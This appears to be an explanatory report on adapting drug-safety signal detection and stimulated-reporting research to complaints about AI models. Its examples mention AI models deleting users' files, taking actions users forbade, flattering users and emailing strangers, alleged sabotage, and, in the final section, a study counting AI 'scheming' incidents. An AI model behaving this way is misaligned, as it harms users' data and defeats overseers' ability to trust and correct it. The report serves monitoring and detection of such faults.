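In a spontaneous reporting system, people report suspected side effects on their own initiative, not as part of a study. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has worked this way since 1964. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held more than 21 million reports from over 130 countries at the end of 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration ran a database called FAERS until 11 March 2026, when it moved the data into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System.

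These reports often give the first warning of a problem. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* cites a study by Tau and colleagues of 228 American drug safety announcements. The FDA's reports were the initial source for 87 of them (38%), and randomised trials were the initial source for 81.

People who take a drug without trouble have nothing to report, so the database doesn't show how many people take it. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists this among the limitations of FAERS, because nobody can calculate how often a side effect occurs without knowing the number of users. Prescription records can help estimate that number, but an unknown share of side effects still goes unreported.

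Regulators avoid the problem by comparing reports with other reports. In the identity N = E × (f × d + a) × q × k, exposure (E) multiplies the count of every kind of complaint about a model, so it cancels out when we divide the count of one kind by the total. The chance of reporting (q) and the number of copies (k) cancel out only if they are the same for every kind of complaint.

### The two-by-two table

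Suppose a lab has received 1,000 reports about a new AI model, and 30 of them say that the model deleted a user's files. The lab has also received 6,000 reports about its other models, 60 of them about deleted files. (These figures, and those in the later AI examples, are invented.)

| | Deleted files | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other models | 60 (c) | 5,940 (d) | 6,000 |

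The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

**PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = 3% / 1% = 3.0**

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, and the two measures are close when the complaint is rare:

**ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (30 × 5,940) / (970 × 60) = 3.06**

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number we would expect if deleted files made up the same share of reports on every model. Deleted files account for 90 of all 7,000 reports, so we would expect about 12.9 among the new model's 1,000:

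**IC = log₂(observed / expected) = log₂(30 / 12.9) ≈ 1.2**

An IC of 0 means the observed number of reports equals the expected number, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected. Here the observed number is 2.3 times the expected number. This is lower than the PRR of 3.0 because the new model's own reports raise the expected number.

A PRR of 3.0 doesn't mean that the new model is three times as likely to delete files. If people used the new model for 10 million sessions and the others for 20 million, both groups produced three deletion reports per million sessions. The PRR would then be high only because the new model received fewer other complaints, 97 per million sessions compared with 297 for the others.

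*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 100 published drug studies, many of which overstated the evidence for cause or misused disproportionality ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Studies that checked these ratios against measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations.

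### Small counts and alert thresholds

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when the expected number is tiny. Suppose the expected number of reports that a model emailed a stranger is 0.02. A single such report would then produce a ratio of 50.

Statisticians deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when few reports support it. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* gives a common version:

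**IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))**

The single email report now gives a ratio of 1.5 / 0.52, or 2.9, instead of 50. If 50 users had reported such emails when we expected one, the ratio would fall only from 50 to 34. In the example of deleted files, shrinkage lowers the IC only from 1.22 to 1.19.

The 0.5 is fixed in advance, whereas empirical Bayes methods use the whole database to decide how strongly to shrink each ratio. The FDA has long used one called the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker. It first estimates how much the ratios vary across all pairs of drugs and side effects. If most are close to 1, an extreme ratio from one report is probably a fluke, and the program shrinks it heavily. It shrinks such ratios less if large ones are common. As reports of a pair accumulate, the program gives that pair's own data more weight. A lab with five models and a few dozen kinds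 of fault would have far fewer pairs from which to estimate this variation.

Regulators also calculate a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, and usually base the alert on its lower end. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

**ROR × e^(−1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))**

The deleted files pass all the usual thresholds that Cutroneo and colleagues list for the three simpler measures:

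| Measure | Example | Usual threshold for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.0, with a chi-square of 25 | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 3.06, with a lower end of 1.96 | Lower end above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports |
| IC with shrinkage | 1.19, with a lower end of 0.58 | Lower end above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes ratio | Requires the whole database | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

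(The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce.)

The choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice of measure, according to the European Medicines Agency's statistical guidance, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). The agency prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because some real side effects raise the risk only slightly.

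Some false alarms are unavoidable. A lab that tracks 50 kinds of fault in 20 models makes 1,000 comparisons, and at the usual ROR threshold about 25 of them would raise an alert by chance. The actual number would probably be higher, because the formula treats every report as independent even when users have copied one another.

### What publicity does to the ratio

A lab can count sessions, so it can track both the ratio and the number of reports per session. The next table shows how each would change in the example if reports on other models stayed the same.

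| What happens to the new model | Deletion reports / all reports | Deletion reports per million sessions | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 / 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Use doubles | 60 / 2,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Publicity triples every kind of complaint | 90 / 3,000 | 9 | 3.0 |
| A server fault triples every kind of complaint | 90 / 3,000 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Publicity triples only deletion reports | 90 / 1,060 | 9 | 8.5 |
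| A new fault triples the number of deletions | 90 / 1,060 | 9 | 8.5 |
| The lab fixes faults behind 500 other complaints | 30 / 500 | 3 | 6.0 |

The ratio is most useful when a model becomes famous or notorious in general. If a story names one fault, the numbers look the same as they would if that fault had become more common. The November 2026 complaints that Claude was sabotaging work were of this kind, so a high ratio for "sabotage" would have shown little. Drug researchers have measured how much a news story or an official warning inflates reports.

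A story about all AI models changes the ratio less. If it tripled deletion reports for every model in the example, the ratio would be 2.9, almost the same as before.

General publicity can trigger a false alert, because the confidence interval narrows as reports accumulate. Suppose only 15 of the new model's 1,000 reports concerned deleted files, which gives a PRR of 1.5. The lower end of the interval is 0.86, too low for an alert. If publicity triples the new model's reports of every kind, the PRR is still 1.5, but the lower end rises to 1.02 and the lab gets an alert. The same publicity can lower the IC. In the original example, the IC falls from 1.2 to 0.8 because the new model now supplies a third of all reports, which raises the expected number.

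The server fault in the table shows a more serious weakness for AI labs. A fault that makes all of a model's answers worse may raise every kind of complaint and leave every ratio unchanged. Several of the confirmed Claude faults could have had roughly this effect. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a factory makes a bad batch of a medicine. The European Medicines Agency suggests also watching for sudden rises in the total number of reports on a product. That total also rises with use and publicity, so a lab would still have to find the cause.

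Another option is to follow the ratio over time. The agency notes that general publicity and changes in use affect the ratio less than they affect raw counts, but that a ratio calculated from all past reports reacts slowly. Suppose a model has 10,000 old reports, 100 of them about deleted files, and receives 100 new ones in a week, 10 of them about deleted files. The share among new reports is 10%, up from 1%, but the cumulative share rises only to 1.09%. A lab that updates its models every few weeks should therefore compare recent periods. The agency adds that research on how well such methods perform is limited.

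### When the comparison misleads

A well-known problem with one product can hide the same problem in another, an effect drug researchers call masking. Suppose an older model is known for deleting files, and its 1,000 reports, 500 of them about deletions, are added to the comparison group. Deleted files now make up 8% of reports on the other models, so the new model's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.4. Removing the older model's reports brings the PRR back to 3.0.

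*Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* used this remedy on VigiBase, which then held 18.7 million reports, 990,119 of them about bleeding. Drugs that prevent blood clots often cause bleeding, so the researchers removed all reports involving them and recalculated the ratios for antidepressants.

In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3% of the comparison group. When the researchers replaced that group with reports on all children's medicines, methylphenidate still showed no strong signal, so masking had not hidden one. They also cite evidence that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases. It may be more common at an AI lab, where one popular model can easily account for half of all reports.

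A viral complaint can also mask a different fault in the same model. If users send 2,000 extra reports that the new model flatters them, the share of its reports about deleted files falls from 3% to 1%, and the PRR for deleted files drops to 1.0. A lab can check for this by leaving complaints about flattery out of both groups.

Duplicates can push the ratio up. If 10 of the 30 deletion reports describe incidents the lab has already counted, the true PRR is about 2.0. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that FAERS contains some extreme cases of duplication, that there is no generally accepted best method for finding duplicates, and that some will probably remain after cleaning. They recommend that someone also read the reports.

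Confounding occurs when the people who use a product already have a higher risk of the problem. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, for example, so diabetes drugs would attract reports of pancreatitis even if they were harmless. Lung surfactants, which doctors give to premature babies with breathing trouble, have very high ratios for collapsed lungs in American reports, although they reduced this risk in clinical trials.

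AI models have different uses too. A coding agent can delete files, but a model that only chats can't. Suppose people use the new model only as a coding agent, and that other coding agents account for 1,000 of the 6,000 comparison reports and 50 of the 60 deletions. Deletions then make up 5% of the reports on those agents. Compared with those agents alone, the new model has a PRR of 0.6, so the deletions may reflect a risk that all coding agents share rather than a fault in the new model.

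But a narrow comparison can hide a real danger. Many cancer drugs harm the heart, so a new one that does the same may look normal beside them. Likewise, if every coding agent deletes files too often, comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

### How often the methods are right

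Khouri and colleagues tested these methods on 399 pairs of drugs and possible side effects. Earlier researchers had classified 165 pairs as real and 234 as false. The side effects were heart attacks, bleeding in the gut, and acute kidney and liver injury. Using all VigiBase reports in which the drug was a suspect, the ROR missed 36% of the real effects and raised a false alarm for 7% of the others. The IC gave almost identical results, but changing which reports they included made a large difference:

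| Reports used to calculate the ROR | Real effects missed | False pairs that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in which the drug was a suspect | 36% | 7% |
| The same, compared only with drugs of a similar type | 52% | 17% |
| Only reports from the drug's first five years on the market | 60% | 3% |
| Reports in which the patient was taking the drug, suspect or not | 24% | 38% |

The method misses most real effects when there are few reports. Its results for a drug's first five years are discouraging for AI labs, which may replace a model within months.

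The 7% false-alarm rate also looks better than it would in routine use, because 41% of the pairs in the test were real. If a regulator screened 10,000 pairs and only 100 were real, the method would flag 64 real effects and about 720 false ones at the same error rates, so only 8% of its alerts would be right.

For almost 60% of the pairs, whether there was an alert depended on which of seven analyses the researchers used. Someone who wanted to raise or dismiss a concern could often find an analysis that gave the result they wanted. Khouri and colleagues recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance and reporting several analyses. When a ratio was close to the threshold, the probability that the effect was real depended on how many analyses raised an alert, ranging from about 30% to 80%.

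Other tests have been less favourable. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* used FDA reports from 2004 to 2009 and measured how often a randomly chosen real effect scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50%. The IC reached 67% on one set of known effects and 62% on another, and the empirical Bayes method reached 66% and 60%.

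Some side effects are also easier to detect from voluntary reports than others. Heart attacks are common among people who take no drugs, so extra cases caused by a drug are hard to notice. Voluntary reports work better for conditions that are rare and often caused by drugs, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Distinctive faults in AI models should likewise be easier to detect from user reports.

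### What happens after an alert

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes what happens after a signal is detected. Reviewers first validate the signal by checking that the evidence is strong enough to justify more work and that the problem is new. If the drug's official information already lists the side effect, they check whether it has become more frequent or more severe. A designated regulator then has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should consider the signal. The committee sets the signal's priority and, if necessary, assesses all the available evidence.

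A lab could start by checking its own system cards and lists of known faults. The old Fable 5 screenshots that people shared in November 2026 would have failed the novelty test immediately.

Reviewers also read individual cases to judge whether the drug was responsible. Their main criteria have close equivalents for a model that may have deleted files:

| Evidence in a drug case | Equivalent for an AI model |
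|---|---|
| The illness began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug | Logs show that the model ran a delete command just before the files disappeared |
| The patient recovered after stopping the drug | The deletions stop when the user returns to the previous version |
| The illness came back when the patient restarted the drug | The same task goes wrong again on the new version |
| Larger doses had a stronger effect | Deletions are more common in longer sessions |
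| Nothing else is likely to have caused the illness | No user command, script or syncing tool explains the loss |
| Other patients fell ill in the same way | Several users lost files after resuming an old session |

Recovery after stopping a drug is weaker evidence against the drug than it seems, because many illnesses pass without treatment. Similarly, a user who gets better results after switching to an older model may also have started a fresh session or an easier task. A relapse after restarting the drug is more convincing, but a doctor can't responsibly restart a drug that nearly killed the patient. An AI lab can safely rerun the newer model on a copy of the user's files, although one good result proves little if the fault is intermittent, as the 2025 compiler error in Claude was.

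In 2025, Codex's performance fell each time it summarised a long conversation, which resembles a dose effect. In user reports alone, such a pattern could also appear because long sessions contain harder tasks.

Case reviews depend on details that drug reports often lack. The public FAERS files omit the written account of what happened to protect patients' privacy, so outside researchers may have to request it under freedom of information law. An AI lab has an advantage when a user submits the whole conversation, which may contain most of the evidence in the table.

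Regulators then look for confirmation in data that don't come from voluntary reports, such as clinical trials and health records. An AI lab's nearest equivalent to health records is its session logs, because they include users who never complained. The lab can also run its own experiments.

The agency's guidance page *Signal management* lists outcomes ranging from no action to urgent restrictions on a drug's use. Regulators sometimes act before the full process is complete, and a company should notify them within three working days of establishing that a safety issue is urgent. Regulators also keep a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, and they give reports of these special attention whatever the statistics show. A lab could make a similar list that includes deleted files, dangerous medical advice and actions the user had forbidden, and review every such report, even if there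 is only one.

### What a lab would need

The ratios are meaningful only if people classify the same problem the same way. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA, in which narrow terms belong to broader groups. AI labs would need a similar vocabulary of faults. A user's "it wiped my project" could be classified as "deleted user files", within a broader group of unwanted actions.

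Terms that are too narrow can hide a signal. If staff spread the 30 deletion reports and the 60 reports on other models evenly over ten labels, each label would have 3 deletion reports against 6 on other models. Every PRR would still be 3.0, but the lower end of each interval would fall from 1.9 to 0.75, so none would raise an alert. Terms that are too broad mix unrelated faults. The European Medicines Agency finds that the second most detailed level of MedDRA works well. The agency treats two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single case might reasonably be unable to choose between them. By that test, a lab should combine "forgot my instructions" with "ignored my instructions", because a user usually can't tell which happened.

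The vocabulary should describe symptoms rather than explanations. For example, "changed code without permission" describes what the user saw, while "sabotage" is a theory about why the code went wrong, and people use that word more after reading it in the news. Staff would also have to apply the terms consistently, since a new classification system could change a ratio even if users reported the same things as before.

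Each report should also record the date, the model and software version, the platform, the type of task and the harm done. The lab could then compare users doing similar work. In large drug databases, analysing reports separately by age group or country finds more real effects and raises fewer false alarms, but the European Medicines Agency warns that small databases may not benefit.

A single lab may have too few models for a good comparison. If several labs pooled their reports, one notorious model would be less likely to mask faults in the rest. But the labs have different customers and feedback buttons, so the pooled ratios might partly reflect how each company collects complaints.

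Finally, a lab would have to test the system on its own past reports, because results from one database don't carry over reliably to another. Most labs probably have too few well-documented faults and false alarms for a precise test. If a method detected seven of ten known faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

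## How much do news coverage and official warnings inflate reports?

Evidence from drug research is mixed on whether publicity increases reports. Most American drug warnings seem to have had little lasting effect on the number of reports, but a few television stories in New Zealand multiplied reports many times over. Drug researchers often assume that publicity caused a rise in reports, and a lab that sees complaints rise after a news story may assume the same.

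Stimulated reporting is an increase in reports caused by publicity or a warning rather than by more harm. If the extra reports concern one side effect of one drug, they also inflate the proportional reporting ratio, a distortion researchers call notoriety bias. Attention can spread to similar drugs, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls the ripple effect.

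A medical test can sometimes separate the effect of publicity from real illness. *In the Literature* (2007) describes a study of emergency-room visits during a wave of news about "flesh-eating" bacteria. Doctors ran 103 tests for the bacterium per 1,000 visits, up from 55 in an earlier period, but the share that were positive fell from 33% to 20%. Testing therefore nearly doubled, while the infections it found rose only from about 18 to 21 per 1,000 visits. The fall in the positive share was not statistically significant, so the true number of infections may have risen more than this.

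### Warnings from the FDA

Most early studies of stimulated reporting looked at one drug or one group of drugs, often after a well-known scare. They show that publicity can inflate reports, but not how often it does. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined 100 drugs for which the FDA had issued an alert. They compared report counts in the two quarters before each alert with the two quarters after, and for 91 of the drugs they also compared four quarters on each side.

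Reports on a drug also change when there is no alert. To measure this, the researchers chose a "sham alert" date five quarters before the real alert and repeated the comparison. They could do this for 43 drugs, and for 61 pairs of a drug and a side effect named in its alert.

| What the researchers counted | Real alerts followed by a rise of at least 50% | Sham alerts followed by a rise of at least 50% | Median change after real alerts | Median change after sham alerts |
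|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports on the drug, two quarters | 7 of 43 | 7 of 43 | +1% | +9% |
| All reports on the drug, four quarters | 12 of 43 | 12 of 43 | +5% | +30% |
| Reports of the named side effect, two quarters | 10 of 61 | 14 of 61 | −3% | 0% |
| Reports of the named side effect, four quarters | 17 of 61 | 33 of 61 | −5% | +59% |

Only the difference in medians in the last row was statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what stimulated reporting would produce. Warnings therefore don't always cause a surge in reports to the database.

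The study is weaker evidence that warnings have no effect. Each sham alert was dated a year before the real one, and the reports that led to the warning may have been accumulating during that year. Without the warning, reports might then have fallen the following year. The researchers also had no prescription data. If a warning led doctors to prescribe a drug less, lower use could have hidden an increase in reports per patient. AdverseEvents, a company that analysed FDA reports with its own software, paid for the study and employed most of its authors.

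Quarterly totals can also hide a short spike. Suppose a drug normally receives 10 reports a day, or about 1,820 in two quarters, and a warning triples that number for a week. The 140 extra reports would raise the total by less than 8%. An AI lab would notice such a week, but this study would not have counted it as a large increase. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes a new FDA dashboard with near-real-time access to reports, which may make short spikes easier to study.

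There were exceptions, and a supplement to the study by Hoffman and colleagues lists the drugs whose reports rose most after an alert. Reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit, rose by 1,022% over two quarters. Reports of anger and aggression on the same drug rose by 685%. The researchers found no pattern by type of drug or subject of the alert, so their results can't be used to predict which warnings will have a large effect.

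### Lawyers' advertisements

American law firms run television advertisements seeking people whom a drug may have injured, and drug companies argue in court that these advertisements inflate the number of adverse event reports. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, tested this using 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs and data on national television advertising from mid-2015 to mid-2016. They checked whether the number of reports on each drug in a given week depended on the previous week's advertising, news coverage, Google searches and FDA safety actions.

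Advertising had no significant relationship with the number of reports, even those filed by lawyers, and allowing for delays of up to two months didn't change this. Reports were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA action and 9% higher after a week with any news coverage of the drug. A ten-point rise in Google searches, on a scale where 100 is a drug's peak, was associated with about 7% more reports. These are correlations, and a newly discovered harm could have prompted both the publicity and the reports. Together, the four factors explained only about 4% of the variation in weekly reports.

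Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, a blog post openly hostile to plaintiffs' lawyers, objects that two months is too short. The advertisements ask viewers to call a law firm, which must interview them and collect records before anyone files a report. For testosterone, lawyers submitted 68% of reports, in bursts that came about six months after the advertising, according to the post. The objection is sound, but one drug can't show that the advertising caused the bursts. For the typical drug in the study, lawyers submitted only 0.6% of reports.

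Tippett and Chen suggest several reasons why viewers did not respond. People may distrust lawyers as a source of medical information, and the advertisements generally don't explain how to report a side effect to the FDA. Some of the risks were already known when the advertisements appeared. The study cannot show how a major news story affects reports, because most of the drugs had no news coverage in most weeks.

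### The Weber effect

Reports may also peak early in a product's life without a scare. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described this pattern for anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain. Later writers generalized it as the Weber effect, in which reports rise for two years after a drug's approval and then fall quickly. The British drugs may have been a special case, since doctors at the time had official guidelines to watch new medicines especially closely for their first two years.

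Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*, looked for the pattern in 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. On average, reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough later data, only six showed a significant decline of the kind the rule predicts. This study came from the same company and again had no figures on use. If more people were taking a drug while its reports stayed level, reports per patient were falling. However, the researchers cite an FDA study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect.

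Some drugs do follow the rule. *Diverging Safety Signals* found an early peak in reports for one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Telling people to watch a drug closely doesn't always produce a sudden rise in reports. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 drugs that European regulators had placed on a list for extra monitoring. It found a gradual increase in reports, but no significant immediate jump for any of the drugs.

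Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In Germany, reports of adverse reactions to ADHD drugs rose between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this mainly to new legal requirements for companies to forward reports of less serious reactions.

Weber himself noted that the decline came from mild reactions, while doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. The popular rule leaves this out. If users of AI models behave the same way, complaints about a new model's tone could fade within weeks even though it deletes files as often as before. A lab should therefore track serious and trivial complaints separately.

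### Thyroxine in New Zealand

About 70,000 New Zealanders took thyroxine, which replaces a hormone their thyroid glands no longer made enough of. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, the only brand the government paid for, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance. The active ingredient stayed the same. The national reporting centre had received 14 reports on thyroxine between 1973 and the change, but it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months afterward.

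*Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) compared reports in the months before and after each of three television stories. After the first story, the median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5. After the second, it rose from 6 to 18.5, and only symptoms the story had named increased significantly. The third story had no significant effect on the total.

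A negative control is usually an outcome that a suspected fault in the product could not have affected. Here the suspected cause is that a television story named some symptoms, so the symptoms it left out are the control. If the tablets alone had caused the extra reports, named and unnamed symptoms should have risen in about the same proportion, because a broadcast can't change what a tablet does. A larger rise in the named symptoms suggests that television influenced what people noticed or reported.

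The control has two weaknesses. Journalists tend to name symptoms that patients are already complaining about, and reports of those symptoms might have grown without the coverage. A story can also lead people to report symptoms it never mentioned, and the comparison then underestimates the total effect of publicity.

A later New Zealand case shows the second weakness. In 2017 the country switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) compared three side effects mentioned on television in autumn 2018 with three that weren't mentioned but had been about equally common in earlier reports.

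| Side effect | Named on television? | Reports a month before any coverage | Reports a month after the television stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |

On average, the named side effects rose by about 13 reports a month and the unnamed ones by about 5. If the groups were otherwise alike, general attention would account for about 40% of the rise in the named side effects. But suicidal thoughts account for most of the difference between the groups, and newspapers had mentioned them months earlier. Reports of foggy brain and brain zaps rose little more than reports of dizziness.

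The timing is stronger evidence that publicity mattered. Total reports on venlafaxine averaged 6 a month before any coverage and 25.5 in the months with newspaper stories. They fell to around their earlier level, then rose to an average of 79 a month while the television stories ran. Patients took the new version throughout, so a constant fault in the tablets would not explain why reports rose and fell with the news.

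MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms, or blame a medicine for ordinary ones, because they expect it to harm them. An experiment using only dummy pills supports the idea that a change of tablet can have this effect without news coverage. *Adverse Events Following a Medication Change* (Faasse, 2012) reports that people who switched to a supposed generic reformulation blamed significantly more side effects on their tablets than people who did not switch.

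#### Was there also something wrong with the tablets?

The national reporting centre thought the thyroxine reports reflected a real problem. Its analysis, *The Eltroxin formulation change* from Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, covers 663 reports up to the end of August 2008. Of these, 622 arrived after the media began covering the issue in mid-June. The other 41 came in the preceding eight months, about three times as many as in the previous 34 years. News coverage therefore can't have started the rise, although patients could already see that the tablets looked different.

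The centre also found that patients described similar symptoms in their own words, with few stock phrases from the news. In 92 reports the patient improved after stopping the new tablets, and in 30 the symptoms returned when the patient took them again. The patients knew which tablets they were taking, which weakens this evidence, because expecting to feel better or worse could have produced the same result. A few reports included blood tests showing too little thyroid hormone, which is harder to explain by expectation alone.

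Other evidence suggests that publicity caused much of the increase. Independent tests found the correct dose in the new tablets, which were equivalent to the old ones on average. Auckland, where the story got less news coverage, had 31% of the population but only 16% of the reports. Three regions with extensive local coverage had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, or about 3.6 times as many per person as Auckland. By spring 2009 reports had fallen almost to their old level, even though around 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new Eltroxin in June. But the patients who had trouble with it may have been among those who switched to another brand.

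A tablet can be equivalent on average and still cause problems for some patients. Medsafe (2009) reminded doctors that switching between brands of the drug, levothyroxine, required thyroid function checks and sometimes a change of dose. Most likely, the switch affected a minority of patients and publicity then greatly increased the number of reports. According to Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* (2013), a British review found that Medsafe had handled the case appropriately, but that finding does not establish what caused the symptoms.

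### Levothyrox in France

France had a much larger version of the same dispute in 2017, when the manufacturer of Levothyrox, another levothyroxine tablet, replaced its lactose with mannitol and citric acid. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that patients attributed about 32,000 adverse effects to medicines that year, mostly to the new Levothyrox, and that these patient reports accounted for 42% of all adverse effects collected. Staff at the reporting centre in Nice reviewed 1,544 patient reports, of which 1,372 concerned Levothyrox. So many reports about one drug can also mask signals about others.

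Viard and colleagues found no pharmacological explanation for the Nice reports. Heavy news coverage made a nocebo effect plausible, and a French national study of about two million patients later found no increase in serious illness after the switch. But the lack of a known mechanism does not show that patients imagined their symptoms, and a study of serious illness can miss fatigue or dizziness.

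In 2019 a French team led by Didier Concordet reopened the question using the manufacturer's own trial, in which 204 healthy volunteers had absorbed the old and new tablets equally well on average. The team found that for more than half of the volunteers, the amounts absorbed from the two versions differed by more than about 10%. They argued that average results could not show whether an individual patient could safely switch.

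Critics replied that absorption also varies when the same person takes the same tablet twice. If this random variation has a standard deviation of about 15%, then about 62% of volunteers who took two identical tablets on different days would still show a difference in absorption of more than 10%. The trial gave each volunteer each version only once, so it could not separate this variation from a real difference between the tablets. A trial that gave each person both versions repeatedly could do so.

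Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the question either. *Hypothyroidism* describes a Dutch study in which patients switched from one brand of levothyroxine to another at the same dose. After the switch, between 24% and 63% had blood tests suggesting too high a dose. Among patients who stayed on the old brand, around 20% had results out of range in either direction. Another study found no change after a switch, so the effect probably depends on which brands are involved. The French evidence therefore supports neither the claim that the new tablets harmed most of those who complained nor the claim that the complaints were entirely a nocebo effect.

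### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Investigators could compare complaints about cars with physical evidence. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. An ill-fitting floor mat had probably trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats that autumn and more in January 2010 over pedals that could stick.

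Complaints to the US highway safety agency rose sharply after the recalls and the news coverage. In about three weeks in early 2010, people reported crashes involving 13 alleged deaths, some dating back to 2005. A chart of complaints by the date they arrived would have suggested a sudden increase in deaths, even though the reported crash dates were spread over several years.

Many people suspected the electronic throttle control. The agency asked NASA engineers to examine it, and in February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The floor mats and sticking pedals were real faults. Data recorders also suggested that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. By August 2010 the agency had examined recorders from 58 cars whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and 35 showed no braking.

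Toyota's critics did not accept that this cleared the electronics. NASA's engineers had warned that failing to find a fault did not prove there was none. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert testified about flaws in the throttle software. Some of the complaints came from real mechanical faults and others probably from driver error, but whether faulty electronics also caused some remains disputed.

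### Why some publicity has a larger effect

These cases differ partly in how many reports there were to begin with. Hoffman and colleagues included a drug in their overall count only if it had at least 40 reports in the quarter of the alert and at least 40 in the quarter before. Venlafaxine, with about 18 a quarter before the news coverage, would not have qualified, and neither would thyroxine. The overall count therefore left out drugs with few reports, for which publicity can cause the largest percentage increase. Publicity can just as easily multiply reports of a rare complaint about an AI model.

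The source and form of the publicity may matter too. Venlafaxine drew about three times as many reports in the months with television stories as in the months with newspaper stories. MacKrill and colleagues think this was because viewers could identify with the patients on screen. The lawyers' advertisements also described alarming injuries, but viewers had reason to distrust them. A screen recording from an ordinary user might therefore prompt more reports about an AI model than a warning from a rival company.

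The New Zealand and French scares also followed a change that patients could see and could not easily refuse. After New Zealand approved alternative brands of thyroxine in October 2008, monthly reports fell from 492 in September to 177 in October and 21 in November. Having a choice may have calmed patients, or those with real problems may have recovered on another brand. An AI lab that moves everyone to a new model might face similar anger. These explanations come from comparing a few cases, and no study has tested them together.

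Publicity can also uncover harm that was already there. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* that this happened with thyroxine, because patients normally report few of the side effects they experience. Tippett and Chen cite estimates from the early 2000s that between 1% and 10% of adverse events reached the FDA.

Suppose an AI model deletes files belonging to 1,000 users and 5% of them report it, giving the lab 50 reports. A news story then persuades another 15% to come forward, so the lab receives 150 more, although the model has not become any worse. These stimulated reports are all accurate. If the lab discarded them because they followed a news story, it would lose three-quarters of its evidence about a real fault.

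## What do public counts of AI incidents measure?

Publicity can also inflate the public counts that journalists and policymakers use to judge whether AI systems are misbehaving more often. In August 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, reported 306 incidents for July, almost twice as many as in June. The Observatory collects posts from the social network X, so its count depends on how many people use AI systems and how readily they post about them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London organisation that runs the Observatory, had already tried to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in posting.

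### From three million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for evidence of AI systems "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that users or developers don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system either hides something or acts against its user's wishes, but not both. A coding agent that openly deletes the wrong files can therefore qualify if an ordinary mistake seems the less likely explanation.

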